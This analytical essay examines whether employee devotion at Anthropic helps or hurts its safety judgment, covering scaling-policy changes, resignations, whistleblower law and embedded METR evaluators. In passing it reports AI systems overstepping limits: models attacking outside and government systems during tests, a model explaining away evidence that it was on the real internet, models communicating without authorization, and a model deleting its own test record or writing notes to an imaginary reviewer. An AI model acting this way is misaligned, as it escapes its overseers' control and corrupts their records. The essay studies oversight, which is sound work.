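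Automated monitors flagged some faulty tasks, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Fatigue and frequent false alarms could explain this without devotion. If 90 of every 100 flags are false alarms, a tired reviewer who dismisses all 100 will be right nine times out of ten but will let every flagged faulty task through. Anthropic says it is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

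All of this comes from the company's own post, which it published a month after disclosing embarrassing incidents, when it had a strong incentive to show examples of caution. The admission about the reviewers is more credible because it doesn't help the company's image.

### Amodei's list and Calvin's list

In October 2026, an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI produced two lists of what Anthropic had done in the previous year. The table follows the summaries in Mowshowitz's account, and items on the same row are unrelated.

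| Amodei: safety choices that cost the company money | Calvin: reasons to doubt the company |
|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law | Building a team to design its own chips |
| Strict filters on dangerous biology | Deals for $500 billion of computing power |
| Delaying the release of Mythos | Claude "leading" 26 percent of AI development tasks |
| Publishing a policy essay on rapid AI progress | Heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research |
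| The clash with the Pentagon | The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Supporting limits on chip exports | A weaker compliance framework that puts no binding limits on using models internally |
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | A letter to Congress about Claude's hacking incidents |
| Long public reports on its models | Commenting that "you can't do safety from second place" |
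| Giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | A draft bill that would override parts of state AI laws |

Amodei called the first four items on Calvin's list ordinary business. He defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility and accepted that the company could have handled the last three items better.

Amodei wrote that trials had shown worrying results about how much the models could help people with dangerous biology. In September, McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company had blocked multiple accounts whose activity could have supported such weapons. Filters that block dangerous biology questions cost money because they also refuse honest customers. If one biology question in 100,000 is dangerous and a filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones, it will turn away about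 1,000 harmless questions for every dangerous one it might stop. A company would also be ruined if its model helped someone start an epidemic, so it has a selfish reason to do some filtering. But Anthropic's rivals face the same risk, and Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's filtering "crazy aggressive", which suggests it goes further than self-interest alone requires.

**Delaying Mythos.** Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at hacking and withheld it from wide release. Customers clearly wanted it. By June, more than 50 cybersecurity leaders had signed a letter asking the US government to lift new restrictions on Anthropic's strongest models, according to Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026). So the delay probably cost sales and kept a dangerous tool away from some criminals for a while. Mowshowitz agrees that the items on Amodei's list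 were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to act as it did, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed it to stop developing models if they outpaced its safety procedures. The third version, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments had stopped making sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (reproduced in Issuepedia, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*).

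Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, called the change a way of showing that Anthropic was "open for business", according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another critical account, grants that the original promises may have been a mistake but argues that a company loses trust by going back on them.

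This looks more like normalized deviance than learning by the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed, because Kaplan cited competitors, not a discovery about safety. Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for, which is a kind of discovery, though about politics rather than models. The company has since delayed a frontier pretraining run, which the new policy did not require. But the delay can't show what its leaders would do when they did not want to stop, which is when the old promise would have mattered most.

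In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said the hacking incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty test setup, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". This is narrowly defensible, because the company's later investigation found no sign that Claude was pursuing anything beyond the exercise. But it also found two kinds of misaligned behavior. Claude had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that it was on the real internet, and it had acted recklessly. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

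Anthropic withdrew its first public account of the incidents, which had described them as closer to operational failures. It wrote that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed, and attributed the mistake to its hurry to disclose. It also walked back the letter to Congress. Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, said publicly that the letter did not reflect the company's best understanding.

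Attachment to Claude, haste, or a lawyer's wish to admit as little as possible to Congress might have made staff quick to accept an innocent explanation. But people inside the company knew the letter was misleading, at least one of them said so openly, and the company corrected it. Rep. Greg Casar's office still judged, in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), that neither lab had answered fully. Anthropic had not released its logs or told Casar how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorized limits. In October, Moon reported in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026) that the company had disclosed its agents' meddling with government sites during testing.

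Amodei and Calvin each chose the items that suited their argument, so counting them would prove nothing. A more serious limitation is that almost every item in the table is a decision by senior leaders about the company's business or politics. The lists therefore provide a good deal of evidence about what Amodei will give up for safety, but very little about what happens when an ordinary employee asks him to give something up.

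### Two resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned on February 9, 2026. In a public letter he wrote that the world was in peril from AI and other crises, and that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety.

Two weeks later the company published the weaker scaling policy, and some readers connected the two events. But The South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* observes that Sharma's letter, which described pressure and a drift in values, made no concrete allegation. Sharma may have been keeping the company's secrets, or he may have felt a general unease without objecting to any particular decision. Either way, colleagues who wanted to fix the problem would not have known from his letter where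 to start.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving the industry, saying neither company was acting responsibly. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

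After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, many messages came in inside the company, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). Anthropic did not immediately comment, but Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that two current employees had publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

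Few companies would let a senior scientist say this in public two months before a stock market listing, which is evidence against the idea that devotion has silenced people at Anthropic. But while Hubinger agreed with Coxon that insiders fear extinction, he didn't accept the charge that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, and he stayed. Like the gloomy public statements described earlier, his statement shows that an employee can say AI may kill everyone without challenging any of the company's decisions.

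Coxon's resignation reached an enormous audience, though its effect on Anthropic is unclear. It may have influenced the company's later decision to delay a training run, but by then Casar had also asked Amodei whether Anthropic would match OpenAI's pause, and 533 Anthropic employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement on slowing AI development.

### What Vendrov could not argue

Public resignations are unusual. Ivan Vendrov's memoir of early Anthropic describes a case that is probably more common, a doubt that never became an objection. He warns that he wrote down very little at the time, reconstructed conversations from memory and changed some identifying details. His account stops in May 2023, and he says he has very little idea what the company is like now.

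Vendrov gives evidence for both sides. He found the leaders responsive to criticism, but he suppressed his doubts because he couldn't win the arguments, and his work left him little time to find better ones. He had joined expecting to help decide how Anthropic would put its models to good use, but found that others had already made most of the decisions. The company was going to automate customer support to earn revenue, raise money and train bigger models. When he told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on what he believed in, the manager advised him to work more hours and do both, which left him to pursue his doubts in his spare time.

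He also worried about the character that both Anthropic and OpenAI had given their assistants, which someone on Twitter had likened to a traumatized bureaucrat. One night he wrote in his journal, "I don't know why this is bad but it is." It's not obvious how a culture that settles questions by argument can use a sentence like that. But OpenAI's testers were about as vague when they said that GPT-4o felt off, and they turned out to be right.

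Vendrov has not been proved right in the same way. His doubts concerned the whole direction of the company, and no later event has settled them. A lab that stopped work whenever an employee had a bad feeling would never finish anything, but it could record those feelings with dates and check a year later whose had come true. The memoir also does not show that devotion to Anthropic kept him quiet. He mentions burnout from his previous startup, the end of a long relationship, and distrust of his own liking for grand theories. Many junior employees at ordinary companies defer to clever colleagues for similar reasons.

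### Why nine in ten staff might agree

In surveys Anthropic released in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*, 91 percent of responding Anthropic employees expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

The employees may simply know more than the public. They see unreleased models and watch each generation improve on the last, and the pace of recent progress suggests they may well be right. Since the public has a similar picture of what models can do now, any advantage the employees have must come from knowing how fast the models are improving.

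Selection could also produce the gap, since someone who thinks AI is overrated has little reason to sit through a culture interview about its dangers. If Anthropic recruited from the general public, selection alone could raise the share from 39 to 91 percent only if people who expect Nobel-level discoveries were about 16 times as likely as others to join and stay. But Anthropic recruits mostly from people who understand AI. If 75 percent of them already expected such discoveries (an invented figure), believers would need to be only a little over three times as likely to join and stay.

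Conformity is the explanation that would worry critics most. An employee who hears from the chief executive twice a month, and from colleagues at lunch, that powerful AI is close may come to believe it without examining the evidence. Or she may privately doubt it but answer the survey as she thinks a colleague should. Employees who ignore company surveys may also be less enthusiastic than those who fill them in.

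A single survey can't separate these explanations, but Anthropic could do so by asking new employees for their forecasts on their first day, before they have attended a talk, and again after a year. If 90 percent already agree on the first day, selection or prior knowledge is responsible. If the figure climbs from 70 to 90 percent, either the evidence or the company has persuaded them. Scoring their shorter-term predictions against events would help to show which.

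The forecast could push safety decisions either way, since it isn't itself a judgment about safety. A person who expects extraordinary AI within four years has more reason to take three odd test runs seriously, but also more reason to think her lab can't spare two weeks.

### Labs with less reported devotion

If devotion sharpens safety judgment, labs that do less to build devotion should have worse safety practices. The best-known independent comparison of those practices is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. A panel of outside experts grades companies on areas such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. None of them scored above a D on preparing for catastrophic loss of control.

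These grades are weak evidence that devotion helps safety. The lab with the most intense reported culture is at the top and Meta is near the bottom, but with only five companies, the most devoted lab would come first about one time in five even if culture had no effect. OpenAI got the same letter grade as Anthropic after losing many of its most safety-minded staff. The grades are also a year old, so they predate Anthropic's new scaling policy and the break-outs at both top-scoring labs.

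Anthropic's founders cared about catastrophic risk before they hired anyone, and that concern could have produced both the culture interviews and the safety research, so the lab might score just as well on the index without the interviews. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, so more open companies score higher, and reviewers who worry about extinction may favor a company that talks about it. Meta and Google, unlike Anthropic, are large firms with many other products, which affects how they spend money on safety regardless of how their AI researchers feel about the mission.

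It isn't clear that xAI belongs among the less devoted labs. Reporters have described long hours there and strong loyalty to its founder, Elon Musk. Savine points out in *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects* that xAI published a risk framework in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4. In January 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualized images of real women and children, and xAI tightened its restrictions after governments in several countries intervened. CNN reported that Musk had complained internally that Grok was too restricted, and that three members of the small safety team had left around that time. If this reporting is accurate, xAI would be an example of attachment to a leader without a safety mission, which should go badly according to both the conditional view and the critics.

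Meta's best-documented failure went through formal review. In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal rulebook of more than 200 pages that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had the chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after the reporter asked about them. Nobody has described chants or vision talks at Meta's AI division, yet its reviewers approved rules that most parents would have rejected immediately.

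Google, on the other hand, has little reported ritual, and its employees have protested together. In 2018 several thousand signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter against military contracts, and TIME reported that they had received no meaningful response. Both campaigns concerned who would use the technology. They show that staff can organize at a company with a weaker shared mission, and that the same kind of protest can succeed once and fail six years later, when the company has more to lose.

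The *Pacing the Frontier* statement allows a rough comparison of how readily employees at different labs speak up. By July 28, 2026, it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's share is striking because the company is much smaller than Google. But Amodei had signed, as had the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, so signing didn't mean defying leadership at those labs. Even so, nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names.

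Incidents are also hard to compare across labs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that their models attacked outside systems during tests, and Anthropic urged other labs to search their own transcripts. If a lab has reported nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it had no such incidents or never looked for them.

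## Whether formal channels and outside checks can offset devotion

If employees could report problems safely and inspectors could see inside, outsiders could more easily tell a safe lab from one that never looks for problems. The conditional view predicts that a devoted lab with both safeguards can judge danger well. This prediction has been only partly tested, because most of the current safeguards are less than two years old.

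### What California protects

American law does little by default to protect someone who reports a danger at a private company. Federal statutes protect whistleblowers only in particular industries, such as railroads and food, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* from the legal think tank LawAI. California's general law covers every industry but protects only reports of illegal acts, and many dangers from AI are legal. In June 2024, soon after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about serious risks (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

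California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, grants part of that request. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, companies subject to the law may not punish a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

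The larger companies must also let covered employees report anonymously within the company. They must send the person who made the report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director the report accuses. At OpenAI in 2026, a team saw models communicating without authorization and nobody escalated it. The board could have learned of it through a channel like this, but only if someone on the team had used it.

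LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps in the California law. The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and courts may have to decide who that includes. It doesn't protect contractors, who often do safety testing, or outside evaluators. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. New York, by contrast, protects people who report a serious danger even if it threatens only one person. California can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes, though a lawsuit could cost the company much more.

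The researcher whose model deleted its own record in three of 200 test runs is probably a covered employee, since testing is her job. But she would struggle to show that three deletions put 50 lives at risk. She could use the anonymous channel if she believed in good faith that they did, but LawAI points out that she could sue over retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for that belief. Her position would be stronger if, after the launch, the company published a materially misleading statement about the model's catastrophic risks, because that would break the law and any employee could report it. SB 53 therefore helps someone who exposes a false statement more than it helps someone who wants two more weeks of tests.

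It's also unclear what the authorities would do with a report. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken the law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear power to make the companies change anything. The attorney general's office has said it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

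### Europe's tool and the stalled federal bill

The European Union's AI Act covers more people. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the act, opened an online tool for reporting violations. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use it. They can stay anonymous, and the European Commission describes a secure inbox where they can answer follow-up questions and track their report. Legal protection against retaliation began only on August 2, 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Transformer suggests that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if they find no expert office at home, but European protections would probably do little for an engineer fired in San Francisco.

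Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. His office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* presents it as a remedy for severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage current and former employees from talking to the government. The bill went to a committee that Grassley doesn't chair. Twenty-two groups wrote to urge that committee's chairman to support it, but Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no further action by June 2026.

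| | California's SB 53 | EU tool for the AI Act | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Covered employees for catastrophic risks, all employees for violations | Anyone with a professional connection to the provider | Current and former AI employees |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and violations of law | Suspected violations of the AI Act | AI security vulnerabilities and violations |
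| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power to act | The EU's AI Office | Congress, the Justice Department or a boss |
| What happens next | Monthly updates on internal reports, with no clear duty on the state to act | Follow-up questions and updates through the inbox | After retaliation, the job back and double back pay |
| Status | In force | In force, with protection since August 2026 | In committee as of June 2026 |

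A federal law could also weaken existing protections. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's leaked draft bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. If Congress overrode SB 53's whistleblower section without replacing it, California employees would again be protected only for reporting illegal acts.

### When reporting feels like betrayal

The labs also have their own rules for raising concerns. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy let staff report breaches anonymously to a designated officer and promised that no non-disparagement clause would prevent anyone from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI publishes its whistleblowing policy, but Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says it offers few specific guarantees and points out that reports go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company.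 Anthropic had not yet released its own whistleblowing policy when that article appeared in late 2025.

A lab can have a good reporting channel that nobody uses. Campaigners who interviewed current and former lab employees in 2025 found that many didn't know about, understand or trust their company's system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it, and another expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal. These are a few remarks from people willing to talk to campaigners, so they don't show how common these fears are.

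The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders, is running an anonymous survey that may provide better data. It has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take part and plans to publish a report. The report won't compare or rank the companies, so employees have less reason to flatter their own. But testing the conditional view requires comparing labs to see whether staff at the most devoted ones trust their channels more or less than staff elsewhere.

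Legal protection makes reporting less risky, but it doesn't make it feel less disloyal. Anonymity doesn't fully solve this either, because if only four people read the transcripts, the researcher's manager can guess who complained. Among well-documented whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, only 13 percent reported anonymously, though people who stayed anonymous are less likely to appear in such records.

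The best reply is to make reporting an ordinary duty. If a lab required testers to log every deleted record the same day, the researcher would be doing her job by reporting one, just as a sailor on a flight deck is doing his when he stops a landing. SB 53 helps a little by requiring companies to tell covered employees about their rights, for instance in a notice that each of them must acknowledge every year. An unused channel may also do some good, because a manager who knows that the researcher could go to the attorney general has a reason to take her seriously, though less of one if he also knows that she never would.

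### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators can examine a lab without waiting for an employee to complain. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, but it decides what belongs in them.

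METR's first results from this kind of access appeared on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep rivals from learning anything that would speed them up.

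The evaluators also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In public, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic privately thought a factor above two was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An employee might have noticed the same difference in wording and thought it too small to argue about.

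The newsletter writer Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. It refuses payment from the labs but accepts free use of their models. Gyges also traces $10 million of its funding to a grantmaker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. With about 35 employees, METR is far smaller than Anthropic. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

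Gyges wrote this in September, before METR's November reports showed that evaluators from the same circle can contradict the company. METR had already done so in May, when it found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey (METR, 2026). But METR disputed measurements, not whether Anthropic should build such models at all, and in that respect its staff resemble the Benedictine visitors.

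In the earlier model, an outside evaluator helps less the more she shares the lab's blind spots. Suppose the lab's reviewers look hard but have a 25 percent chance of sharing a blind spot, so they catch a flaw 70 percent of the time. The lab then adds one outside evaluator, who catches and reports half of the flaws she is able to see. The chance of catching a flaw rises to 85 percent if she has none of the lab's blind spots, 79 percent if she has half of them, and only 73 percent if she has all of them. A lab would therefore gain most from evaluators with different backgrounds. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has talked to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

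Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own view, proposes another remedy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which is for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from fast progress, could then check the reasoning and spot any evaluators who are too friendly. This answers much of Gyges' complaint in principle, but Anthropic's redactions in November removed much of what those scientists would have needed.

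METR also has no power to delay a launch, unlike the Navy's independent safety offices under SUBSAFE. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't influence a company's decisions. METR's November reports corrected what the public knew about models that had existed since July, but they don't show that an evaluator can change a launch decision.

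### Subpoenas and closed ranks

Unlike METR, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can order a company to hand over documents and order its executives to testify. In 2026 it made such demands of AI labs.

FTC lawyers are outside the labs' social circle, and they can get a document even if the employee who wrote it is loyal to the lab. If the researcher records her three odd runs in Slack and her manager replies that she should drop the matter, investigators may later read both messages. But the agency's job is to stop unfair or deceptive business practices, so it is better placed to investigate whether a company misled its customers than whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

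Such pressure could also make a devoted staff defensive. In Turner and Pratkanis' experiments, cohesive groups made poor decisions when failure would embarrass them in public. Anthropic's letter to Congress about Claude's hacking incidents, which the company later walked back, may be an example. Employees who expect lawyers to read their messages may also stop writing down half-formed doubts. Anthropic's habit of arguing on Slack depends on people writing freely.

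However, Anthropic found those incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, and one of its researchers publicly corrected the letter. So pressure made the company both more defensive and better informed. Regulators can reduce defensiveness by making disclosure routine. Under SB 53, companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Staff have less reason to treat reports as a betrayal if every lab has to file them. An agency could also go easier on companies that promptly report their own mistakes, as the Navy did with the seaman who lost a tool.

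### Signs an outsider could check

**Concerns raised and upheld.** Large developers already have to compile internal reports for their directors every quarter, so they could publish the totals without revealing secrets. No reports in a year from a company of 5,000 people would be more worrying than 40. If the company upholds nearly all reports, employees may be reporting only what they can prove. If it upholds almost none, the reports may be poor or the investigators may be dismissive, and an outside evaluator could find out which by reading a sample of the rejected ones.

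An evaluator with access to personnel records could compare the careers of people who objected under their own names with those of similar colleagues. One lab would have few objectors, so evaluators would have to combine several years or several labs. If 20 percent of staff win promotion in a given year, 20 objectors would receive about four promotions on average if objecting had no effect, but they would receive one or none about 7 percent of the time by luck alone. Outsiders can see departures more easily, but they learn only who left. Ethan Perez and Evan Hubinger both spoke frankly in public while working at Anthropic, and their later careers will be some evidence of how it treats candor, though a new hire might not get the same treatment as these well-known researchers.

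The closest public example of a junior employee delaying a launch is Anthropic's decision to discard three days of training after staff saw a model writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, but the company hasn't said who spotted the notes or how senior they were. To show whether junior staff can delay a launch, a lab could log every delay, including its length, the seniority of the person who asked for it and what the extra tests found. Some of the concerns should turn out to be false alarms. If every delay uncovered a real flaw, junior staff are probably waiting for proof before they speak. METR could ask Anthropic for such a log now, and Anthropic could hardly argue that disclosing an employee's seniority would help a rival build better models.
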